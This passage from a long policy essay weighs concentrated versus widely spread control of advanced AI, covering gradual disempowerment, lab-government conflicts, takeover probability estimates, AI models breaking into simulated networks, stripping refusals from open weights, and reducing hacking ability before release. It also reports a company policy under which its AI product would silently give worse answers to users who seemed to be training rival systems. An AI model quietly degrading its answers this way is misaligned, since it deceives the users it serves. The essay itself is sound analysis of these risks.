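The last step is entrenchment. Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, the army changed sides, the economy failed or protests became too large to suppress by force. AI could weaken several of these threats at once. Automated police would not disobey orders out of sympathy for protesters, and AI systems could help to train successors that keep the same loyalties after the original rulers have gone. Stead and Hobbs include durability in their definition of extreme concentration. It is also the hardest part of the argument to test. Many past rulers wrongly believed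 their rule would be permanent, and observers at the time often agreed.

### Losing power without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way most people could lose power without anyone trying to take it, unlike in the scenarios above.

One argument is that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs artists and audiences. If AI became a cheaper or better substitute in each role, a firm that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a ministry that took three weeks to reach a decision would come under pressure to let software reach it in a minute. Each substitution may be sensible, but together they would remove institutions' reasons for paying attention to people.

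Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to prevent this by voting, because pressures in one area, such as the economy, affect others, such as politics. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing policy and public opinion, and the resulting policies make the companies richer. Voters might want to use the state to protect their economic position just as they were losing both that position and their influence over the state.

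Oil-rich countries offer a partial test. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens, and many of them have been autocratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it remained one and put much of the money into a public fund. This suggests that institutions built early can survive a large change in the state's source of income. The comparison is less useful for the rest of the argument, because oil never replaced Norway's civil servants, soldiers or writers. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the loss could be effectively irreversible is therefore based on reasoning about incentives, without a close precedent.

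Gradual disempowerment need not concentrate power. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, an essay on how these risks fit together, distinguishes power concentration, in which a few actors hold most of the power, from a "power shift", in which many actors hold it but none of them is human. Thousands of competing AI-run companies would be decentralised, but that should not reassure anyone, because humans would not hold the power.

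In a middle case, a human elite ends up in control without staging a coup. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, discusses this case in an interview that Qureshi presents. She doubts that checks and balances that developed over centuries, at human speed, will carry over to vast AI workforces. For example, a court that takes a year to rule against an unlawful programme cannot do much if the programme finishes in a week.

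The difference matters for prevention because investigators can look for a conspirator or a hidden loyalty, but they would find neither if ordinary managers were just cutting costs. Wide access to AI wouldn't stop the process either, and cheap AI in every office might speed it up.

### A company or a government?

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a pseudonymous essay (nonplus, 2026), considers heads of government a greater danger than the labs, which public argument tends to focus on because they own the models. The essay attributes most of the risk to routes that involve a head of government. It argues that a company would first have to overcome its own government, whose officials could notice the danger and intervene.

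SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, gives some idea of how much independent power a company can already have. *Sovereignty for sale* (Freedman, 2026) recounts how Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, limited Ukraine's use of Starlink to attack Russian territory, and later blocked Russia from using it, which disrupted the Russian army's drones and artillery. Neither government could overrule him. Freedman contrasts them with the United States, which also depends on SpaceX but can ultimately force an American company to comply through regulation or economic threats. A foreign country that depends on an American AI lab has leverage more like Ukraine's.

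Freedman's example of such pressure was the US government's treatment of Anthropic. In early 2026 the Department of Defense wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump told federal agencies in late February to stop using its products, and the department moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

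The dispute supports the view that a state can hurt a frontier lab badly and fast. But the government could punish Anthropic without losing much because other labs sold models of similar quality. In Cotra's scenario there is no adequate substitute, so officials who banned the leading model would weaken their own government. Two of the main objections to the company takeover scenario, state power and competition between labs, are therefore linked, because the government's power over any one lab depends partly on that lab having close competitors.

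The dispute also complicates the view that governments protect the public from companies. Here a company was trying to keep limits on what an executive branch could do with AI, and the executive was trying to remove them. Whether or not a private firm should set such limits, its refusal was a small obstacle to the executive, and the courts were a larger one. A fully obedient AI workforce would not present the kind of obstacle that the company did.

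A state that can restrain its labs may choose not to. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, criticises the agreement that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The agreement was "morally binding", left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to impose sanctions. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, which makes the arrangement somewhat firmer. Even so, the argument that governments will stop a dangerous company holds only if officials can see what is happening inside it and are not friends, clients or future employees of the people they are supposed to stop.

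One response is for the state to nationalise AI companies. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering its government, and worried about how much say it would give the executive branch over what AI systems are trained to value. Some commentators want nationalisation for the sake of accountability. Brock (2026), in *Too Big to Nationalize*, argues that a company's relationship with society changes once it becomes critical infrastructure, and that the state should take SpaceX because Musk uses Starlink to run a private foreign policy. Galloway (2026), in *Nationalize SpaceX*, calls nationalisation "a dimmer, not a switch", meaning that it comes in degrees. At the low end, utilities stay private, but the state sets their prices and they often need a regulator's permission to cut off someone's heating in winter. Both are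 writing about satellites, but SpaceX also owns xAI, and the same range of options exists for AI.

A single national AI project would come close to fully concentrating control of advanced AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Supporters expect such a project to be more secure and to avoid a race among American companies. Its main effect on the distribution of power would be to remove obstacles to concentrating it, since the government would have no rival suppliers to turn to and no independent company could refuse its requests. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, came down against centralisation, chiefly because of the power it would concentrate. A project that answers to a legislature and shares its models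 with courts and opposition parties would concentrate power much less than one that reports to the president's office.

Nationalisation would not necessarily take power away from an AI company. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government places all American AI development under a council of officials and lab executives. Apex, an AI company, gets only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Six years after the story begins, its executives guide every major decision, without ever having stopped the council from meeting. Asking whether a company or a government is more likely to hold power may therefore miss a combination of the two, in which a head of government has legal authority and an army, and a lab has the AI that the government and army have come to rely on.

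### How likely is it?

In an essay published on 26 November 2026, nonplus estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, these cases contribute 11.5 percentage points to the overall probability, before adding any cases in which either assumption fails.

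Routes led only by the head of an AI company account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who joins forces with a leading AI company. China's shortage of computing power makes the autocratic route look difficult in the next few years, but the estimate covers the rest of the century, which gives China a long time to build chip factories. A current democracy could also become an autocracy in that time.

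The essay's ranges are wide, and by its own account they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can expose inconsistencies, but it adds no observations. Because the threshold is low, the 23% also excludes some grim outcomes. For example, a ruling party of 5,000 that disempowered everyone else would not count, although it could meet Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme concentration.

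*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each of the 24 kinds of risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

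The experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm from "power centralization" was 18% (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8%) if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 11% with pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The estimate for competition between AI developers fell further, from 16.6% to 7%, which suggests that the experts saw racing as easier to moderate than the concentration of power. One expert called the concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

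The 18% figure covers more than the chance of a tiny group taking over by 2030. The category also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe could mean authoritarian lock-in, more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A technology worth trillions could cause losses of that size without anyone seizing a government. The 18% and nonplus's 23% don't show that two independent methods agree, because they concern different events over different periods.

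Saeri and colleagues also point out that their participants were specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Such specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The confidence interval measures how precisely the survey estimated the panel's average opinion, and that opinion could still be wrong. The experts disagreed more about power centralisation than about dangers such as cybercrime, where they can count past cases.

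The more detailed work on routes to a takeover comes from a fairly small circle of people, so agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours profile and works at Forethought, which published the essay against a single Western project and carried nonplus's estimates in its newsletter. The Delphi study drew on a much wider group but covered a much broader question.

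## What is the case for keeping the most capable AI in few hands?

Many people want only a few organisations to hold the most capable models, even though they take seriously the possibility that a small group could use AI to seize power, which is a reason to spread control. Their arguments can hold even if those few organisations are no wiser than anyone else. They worry about what malicious or careless people would do with such models, and about labs cutting safety work to stay ahead of many rivals. They also point out that nobody can take back weights after publishing them, and that a government can inspect five developers more easily than five hundred.

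### Misuse by many people

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to build one, governments would have had to confiscate glass and watch everybody closely, and would probably still have lost many cities.

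Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and no mechanism reliably solves problems that need global cooperation. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half for over a decade.

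Even very rare motives matter when enough people can act on them. If one person in ten million would use a weapon of mass destruction, a technology that gives a billion people access to one arms about a hundred who would use it. Bostrom argues that a technology is dangerous in this way if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. A technology that let five semi-skilled people build one small nuclear device in a year might not threaten civilisation, but one that let them make a germ that could kill billions in the same time would.

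Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as intended, so making AI more obedient would not prevent it. But the risk of misuse is more a reason to limit who controls models than to limit who can use them. A lab can serve a billion people with a model that refuses to help with weapons, and can suspend the accounts of people who keep asking, but someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. The argument depends on the few holders not misusing the model themselves, and it does not account for what many well-meaning holders could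 do to defend against attacks.

### How dangerous are current models?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from hacking. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran on simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder networks, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

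Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs at a simulated network attack, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The simulation had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a real company with alert defenders would probably be harder to attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

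The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what OpenAI's customers can do. The test is closer to normal conditions for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can try to remove the safeguards. If open-weight developers match these models after a few months, as they have on some general tests, many more people will have a model that can hack this well.

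Labs are withholding some models for this kind of reason. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. It also reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing. Withholding such models keeps them from criminals but widens the gap between the models available inside the labs and those available outside.

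### One bad decision among many

Well-meaning holders can cause a disaster too. In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people each judge whether an action is wise and any one of them can take it alone. Even if they all want the best outcome, the most optimistic one determines whether the action is taken. If five labs can each publish the weights of a similar model, one that wrongly thinks publishing is safe can cause a disaster even if the other four judge the model too dangerous.

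If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of a catastrophic release or use, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each holder has a 1% risk of failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 5% with five holders and about 87% with two hundred. But this calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and the 87% figure depends heavily on that assumption.

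| How the holders' risks are related (average 1% each) | 5 holders | 200 holders |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.9% | 87% |
| Equal chance that everyone's risk is 0.1% or 1.9% | 4.8% | 58% |
| All fail together or none does | 1% | 1% |

The middle row represents uncertainty about the technology. If nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, adding holders matters less than it seems, because in half the cases the model is fairly safe in everyone's hands. The bottom row would apply if every holder ran the same model with the same hidden flaw, and the same trigger set off that flaw everywhere. Deliberate misuse is probably closer to the top row, since two hundred strangers have separate motives.

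Dependence between labs can also raise the risk, because one lab's release may prompt its rivals to release too, and *p* itself may rise with the number of competitors. There is also no reason to assume that a sole holder would have the same 1% risk. A single holder with a 5% risk is about as dangerous as five with 1% each. Risk also accumulates over time, so if the 1% were an annual figure, one holder would have about a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe within fifty years.

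### Released weights cannot be recalled

A lab that is unsure how dangerous a model is has reason to wait before publishing its weights, because it cannot take them back afterwards. Publishing also leaves the developer less able to monitor use or update safeguards, as Baptista (2026) explains in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

Moonshot tested whether a developer could reduce the danger before publishing a model. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training on practical tasks (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). As that training increased, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had intended this. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practical tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both and kept the general coding work.

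Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Within three attempts, the version without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The new training therefore added about 57 percentage points, and the removal reversed 9.5 of them, or a sixth.

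The experiment shows that a developer can make an open model somewhat worse at hacking while keeping it good at coding, but not that filtering makes a strong open model safe. Hacking and coding skills overlap, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing knowledge back in. One developer's restraint also achieves little when a less cautious one publishes something similar. An attacker could instead use DeepSeek's open model, V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

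Moonshot defended the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months. That is a reasonable test of whether a release adds a new danger, but an incomplete one, because those closed models run on their owners' servers with safeguards in place. Governments may soon set the standard themselves. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding software flaws, according to Baptista.

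Irreversibility is also an argument against concentration, because if a group used exclusive control of AI to entrench itself in power, that would be hard to reverse too. Waiting to publish a model preserves the option to publish it later only if the people holding it are still willing to, or others can still make them. Closed weights can also leak, as Meta's LLaMA did, so keeping a model closed only makes an irreversible release less likely.

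### Racing and safety work

Bostrom's paper also describes a danger from powerful actors rather than from crowds. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had shown a 1% chance of ignition and it would have taken ten more years to settle the question. The project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, fearing that Germany would not wait. Many of its scientists justified their work by the threat of a German bomb but carried on after Germany's defeat.

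Commercial competition puts similar pressure on AI labs. Suppose two equally advanced labs are each deciding whether to test a new model for three months or skip the tests, and testing cuts the chance that the winning lab's model causes a disaster from 5% to 1%. If both labs make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning the market. If only one skips the tests, its chance rises to 90%.

If a lab skips the tests while its rival runs them, its chance of winning without a disaster rises from 49.5% to 85.5%, or by 36 percentage points. The overall chance of disaster rises from 1% to 4.6%, or by 3.6 points. A selfish lab will therefore skip the tests unless it thinks a disaster would be more than ten times as bad for it as winning would be good. It has even more reason to skip them if it expects its rival to skip them too. But if both skip the tests, both are worse off than if both had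 run them.

A lone developer would not feel this pressure, but the contest to become one would be fiercer than an ordinary commercial race. If winning brought lasting dominance worth ten times the original prize, the lab would test only if a disaster would be at least a hundred times as bad as the original prize was good. A rule that made both labs test would remove the temptation to skip testing and leave both in business.

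In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and argues for slowing capability growth so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Anthropic's strategy has been to lead by example and attract staff and customers who care about safety, which puts pressure on other labs to match it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

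### Inspecting a few developers

Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a machine that could produce a dangerous virus. The same reasoning applies to AI. If inspecting each developer properly takes a resident team of 20 experts, five labs need 100 inspectors and 200 developers need 4,000, and few people have the skills. Tests like the one on Zero Energy also need a version of the model without safeguards, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed, and it is practical to persuade or compel five companies to do that.

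A small group of developers can also reach agreement quickly, though something else has to make the agreement binding. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Eleven weeks later, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

Oversight also gets harder if there are too few labs. Inspectors who deal with several labs can compare one lab's claims with another's results and hire experts from any of them. A government that depended on a single lab would have neither advantage.

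### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

In the second essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would leave several labs in business under common rules. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
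- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers including biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. The government could block training and internal use as well as public release, through a defined administrative process.
- Evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build its successors, which VandeHei and Allen give as 60 to 90 days.
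- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would pair domestic rules with tighter controls on China's access to chips and data centres, better protection of model weights, and action against distillation.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". The phrase usually means that an industry dominates its regulator. Sacks complained that the rules would impose fixed costs that big labs could absorb but start-ups could not. A compliance bill of $20 million a year, for example, would take 0.2% of a company's revenue if it earned $10 billion, but all of it if it earned $20 million. He also said the plan could not work for the many small custom models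 that businesses now use.

Amodei's proposals apply to frontier models, so a well-drafted law could exempt most of those businesses. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their guardrails. A threshold high enough to meet Sacks's objection would exempt some of the models that raise concerns about misuse. A lower threshold would cover more of them, but also developers who could not afford to comply. Either threshold would put open-weight developers near the frontier, such as Moonshot, in a difficult position, because a regulator that missed a danger before release could not recall the weights.

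Sacks had also argued in September that labs need no permission from Washington to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) endorses that point. Anthropic has since slowed down somewhat, delaying the training of its next model from November to January and now waiting 14 days before using a new model for research on improving capabilities. Amodei answers that voluntary restraint cannot protect the public because "all it takes is the defection of one company". In the example of the two labs, if only one tests, the main effect is that it loses the market to its rival.

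Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a few companies racing for market share is likely to lead to terrible outcomes, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace. Anthropic could both lose and gain, because the power to block internal training would hurt a leading lab most, while action against distillation would protect its lead. Whether the plan entrenches the large labs would depend on details such as who licenses the testers, where the threshold falls and whether small firms get help with the costs.

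### If only one holder remained

The argument for keeping the most capable AI in few hands, taken to its limit, would put it under a single controller. In a 2006 essay, Bostrom used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant AI system. Even a set of global rules could qualify if it included effective enforcement.

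The vulnerable world hypothesis gives some support to a singleton, because Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far stronger policing and global governance. He adds that this does not settle whether such a world order is desirable. A company with the only superintelligence might have a singleton's power without a democratic government's accountability.

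A sole developer of superintelligence could also be wrong. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb would explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, and certainly no more than 8 million. They had assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion, but it did, and the force was 15 million tons. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. An expert, well-funded project with sole control of its design had missed a basic fact, and a sole developer of superintelligence would have no rival to catch a similar mistake.

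Shared limits would restrain several developers without making one of them dominant. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

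Nuclear weapons show what such limits can and cannot achieve. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other nonproliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one. Nonproliferation efforts did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building up arsenals that peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

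## What is the case for spreading advanced AI widely?

Supporters of spreading advanced AI generally accept that some people would misuse it. They argue that a few powerful holders are dangerous too, and that a society with many capable people, firms and institutions can cope better with both dangers. They differ on what to spread. Some want everybody to have a powerful personal AI, while others would settle for more independent researchers, or for professional bodies that can turn down a lab's product. In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht groups several such proposals by their shared interest in decentralisation, but concedes that the grouping is imperfect.

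### Many holders can check one another

A constitution that divides power does not depend on finding a virtuous ruler. The American federalists wanted one office-holder's ambition to counteract another's, and Barak applies this idea to AI in the Windows on Theory essay. He credits the survival of the United States to checks and balances rather than to virtuous presidents, and concludes that nobody, including an AI system, should have a monopoly on intelligence. He also distrusts appeals to emergency, and thinks the loss of liberty in the McCarthy period was not worth it even though there were many Soviet spies.

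Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar argument against trusting the most careful lab. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he criticises what the blogger Scott Alexander calls "plan C". Under this plan, safety-minded labs would build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, use the lead to make it safer, and release it just before careless rivals caught up. Buterin says this is equivalent to openly seeking dominance, since both plans assume that "we are the good guys". EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarises a further objection: if several labs followed plan C, each might see the others as a danger, leading to an arms race.

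Labs can check one another only if they are reasonably independent, but several rent computers from their competitors. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a federal system with checks beyond the industry. People, the state and enterprises would restrain one another and the most influential AI systems, which the paper treats as a fourth actor without claiming that they are persons. The proposal assumes a liberal democracy, so it offers little help to people living under an autocracy.

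### Power and dependence

Power can also change the person who holds it. People behave well partly because they need one another. For example, a manager who lies loses staff, and a politician who breaks promises loses allies. Someone with sole control of superintelligence might need nobody, and everyone nearby would have a reason to flatter them. Good intentions at the start are therefore weak protection. An organisation with that much power would also attract people who want it for themselves.

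The essay *the technology of liberalism* makes the argument from history, linking the fortunes of ordinary people to whether the technologies most important for national power distribute that power and make people depend on one another. By that standard, giving AI to more people is only half of what is needed, because people with obedient AI workforces would no longer depend on everyone else.

Concentrated control of advanced AI would be a moral problem even if the ruler were benevolent. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, so on this view a slave with a kind master is still unfree. In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) similarly argues that if people keep their civil liberties after artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrives, it will be because whoever controls the ASI allows them to.

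### Helping defenders more than attackers

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit alone will not lead to the right one. He calls his alternative d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he explains this as building technologies that favour defence over attack and do not require handing more power to a central authority.

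His example is an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Pocket devices detect the virus in the air, buildings already filter it out, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out within two months.

Such a defence would not need everyone to cooperate. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtering halves that to 1.5. If 60% of people follow the protocol and it prevents 80% of the infections they would have passed on, the average falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8), or 0.78. Because this is below 1, the outbreak would shrink.

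Buterin thinks decentralised societies do best when defence is easy, and otherwise tend to end up under the rule of the strongest. The reason is clearest in a toy model. One aggressor holds a share *s* of the world's resources, a fraction *c* of the rest joins the defence, and each unit of defence stops *k* units of attack. The aggressor wins if

*s* > *ck* ÷ (1 + *ck*)

| What one unit of defence can stop | Share needed to beat everyone else united | Share needed if only half of the rest join in |
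|---|---|---|
| 4 units of attack | 80% | 67% |
| 1 unit of attack | 50% | 33% |
| A quarter of a unit | 20% | 11% |

OpenAI's 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute is close to the lowest threshold in the table, but compute is only one resource, and the model leaves out armies, laws and geography. Still, if attack were four times as effective as defence, many smaller holders could not count on being safe just because together they held most of the total.

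Buterin criticises people who want to decentralise AI without attending to defence. Where attack is easier than defence, he says, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent control as a protector. He also rejects central control for the sake of defence, because a central authority may be dangerous or wrong. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which he says took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

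AI probably helps defenders more in some fields and attackers more in others. A software company can use a model to find and fix flaws in its own code before criminals find them. But an attacker needs only one flaw, and many hospitals and water companies are slow to install fixes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that American agencies and eight technology companies have urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers) after recent advances in code-breaking. Mowshowitz argues that some future AI discoveries could have terrifying consequences if American closed models did not have a large lead.

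That is a good argument for letting defenders use a dangerous capability first. It supports a delay of months more than it supports permanent secrecy, because the delay helps only if people use it to make repairs.

### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, society cannot rely mainly on keeping models away from dangerous people. They want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one. They say the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

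Narayanan and Kapoor take AI's potential seriously but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. Their earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies, rather than with a separate species. In their newer essay, they also criticise people who use slow institutions as an excuse to preserve the status quo. If clinical trials would hold up AI-designed medicines, for example, they want to know how to make the trials faster.

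Expert recommendations alone will not produce resilience. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Buterin's d/acc essay suggests making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A power company would then have a financial reason to secure its machines, although liability is a weak incentive for a firm that could never pay for the damage.

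### Knowledge that a central authority lacks

Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* asks how to build systems for people whose needs and purposes nobody can fully know in advance. It contrasts centrally designed order with order that emerges from many people's choices, as in markets and science. A rule against discussing drug doses, for instance, might protect a teenager but obstruct a nurse, and a lab with a billion users cannot anticipate every such case.

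In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues object to the usual goal of building autonomous systems that outperform people. They regard intelligence as social, and argue that this goal tends to concentrate decisions in an engineering elite. They prefer AI that adds to human creativity and cooperation.

The value of local knowledge does not settle which local group should be in charge. Groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute want to move authority to the communities that AI affects. Alex Chalmers, in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, asks who would define those communities and what would stop articulate activists from dominating them. He adds that a network of small, community-owned models would still need somebody to pay for computers, set technical standards and settle disputes. Community ownership would not decentralise AI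 production if the process itself requires centralisation.

Chalmers instead favours decentralisation within constitutional limits. He draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that users had managed for generations. Many such arrangements failed, but in those that lasted, the people who made the rules also used the resource and lived with the consequences. They monitored one another and so learned whether the rules worked. The lasting arrangements also had overlapping safeguards, so one failure did not cause the whole system to fail.

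Farmers in eastern Spain, for example, share out water through local associations, and a tribunal in Valencia that has met for at least five centuries settles disputes between them. Chalmers would arrange the governance of AI in similar layers. Oncologists would set norms for cancer care because they learn what works by treating patients. States, alone or together, would handle tasks such as securing the weights of frontier models and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

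Under this plan, a medical board could refuse to certify a practice that used an unsafe tool, an insurer could charge the practice more, and a public hospital could decline to buy the tool. A lab might capture a single regulator, but here it would have to satisfy all of these institutions. Chalmers concedes that the plan would not end the concentration of frontier development in a handful of labs.

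One reader of the essay doubted that Ostrom's cases apply to AI, because the fishermen she studied wanted to preserve the fishery, whereas taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars might call them unsafe in order to protect their own jobs. Another, in a comment on the Cosmos Institute site, argued that institutions resist power only when the people inside them can withstand the consequences of refusing. A medical board whose members would lose their careers by rejecting a popular AI tool will probably approve it. Courts and employment law would therefore have to protect people who refuse, as well as give them the formal right to do so.

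### A research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants to spread the ability to do frontier research without releasing everything. In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons. He still objects to a few companies deciding who may work at the frontier and what they may research.

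Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training rival systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. He objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make.

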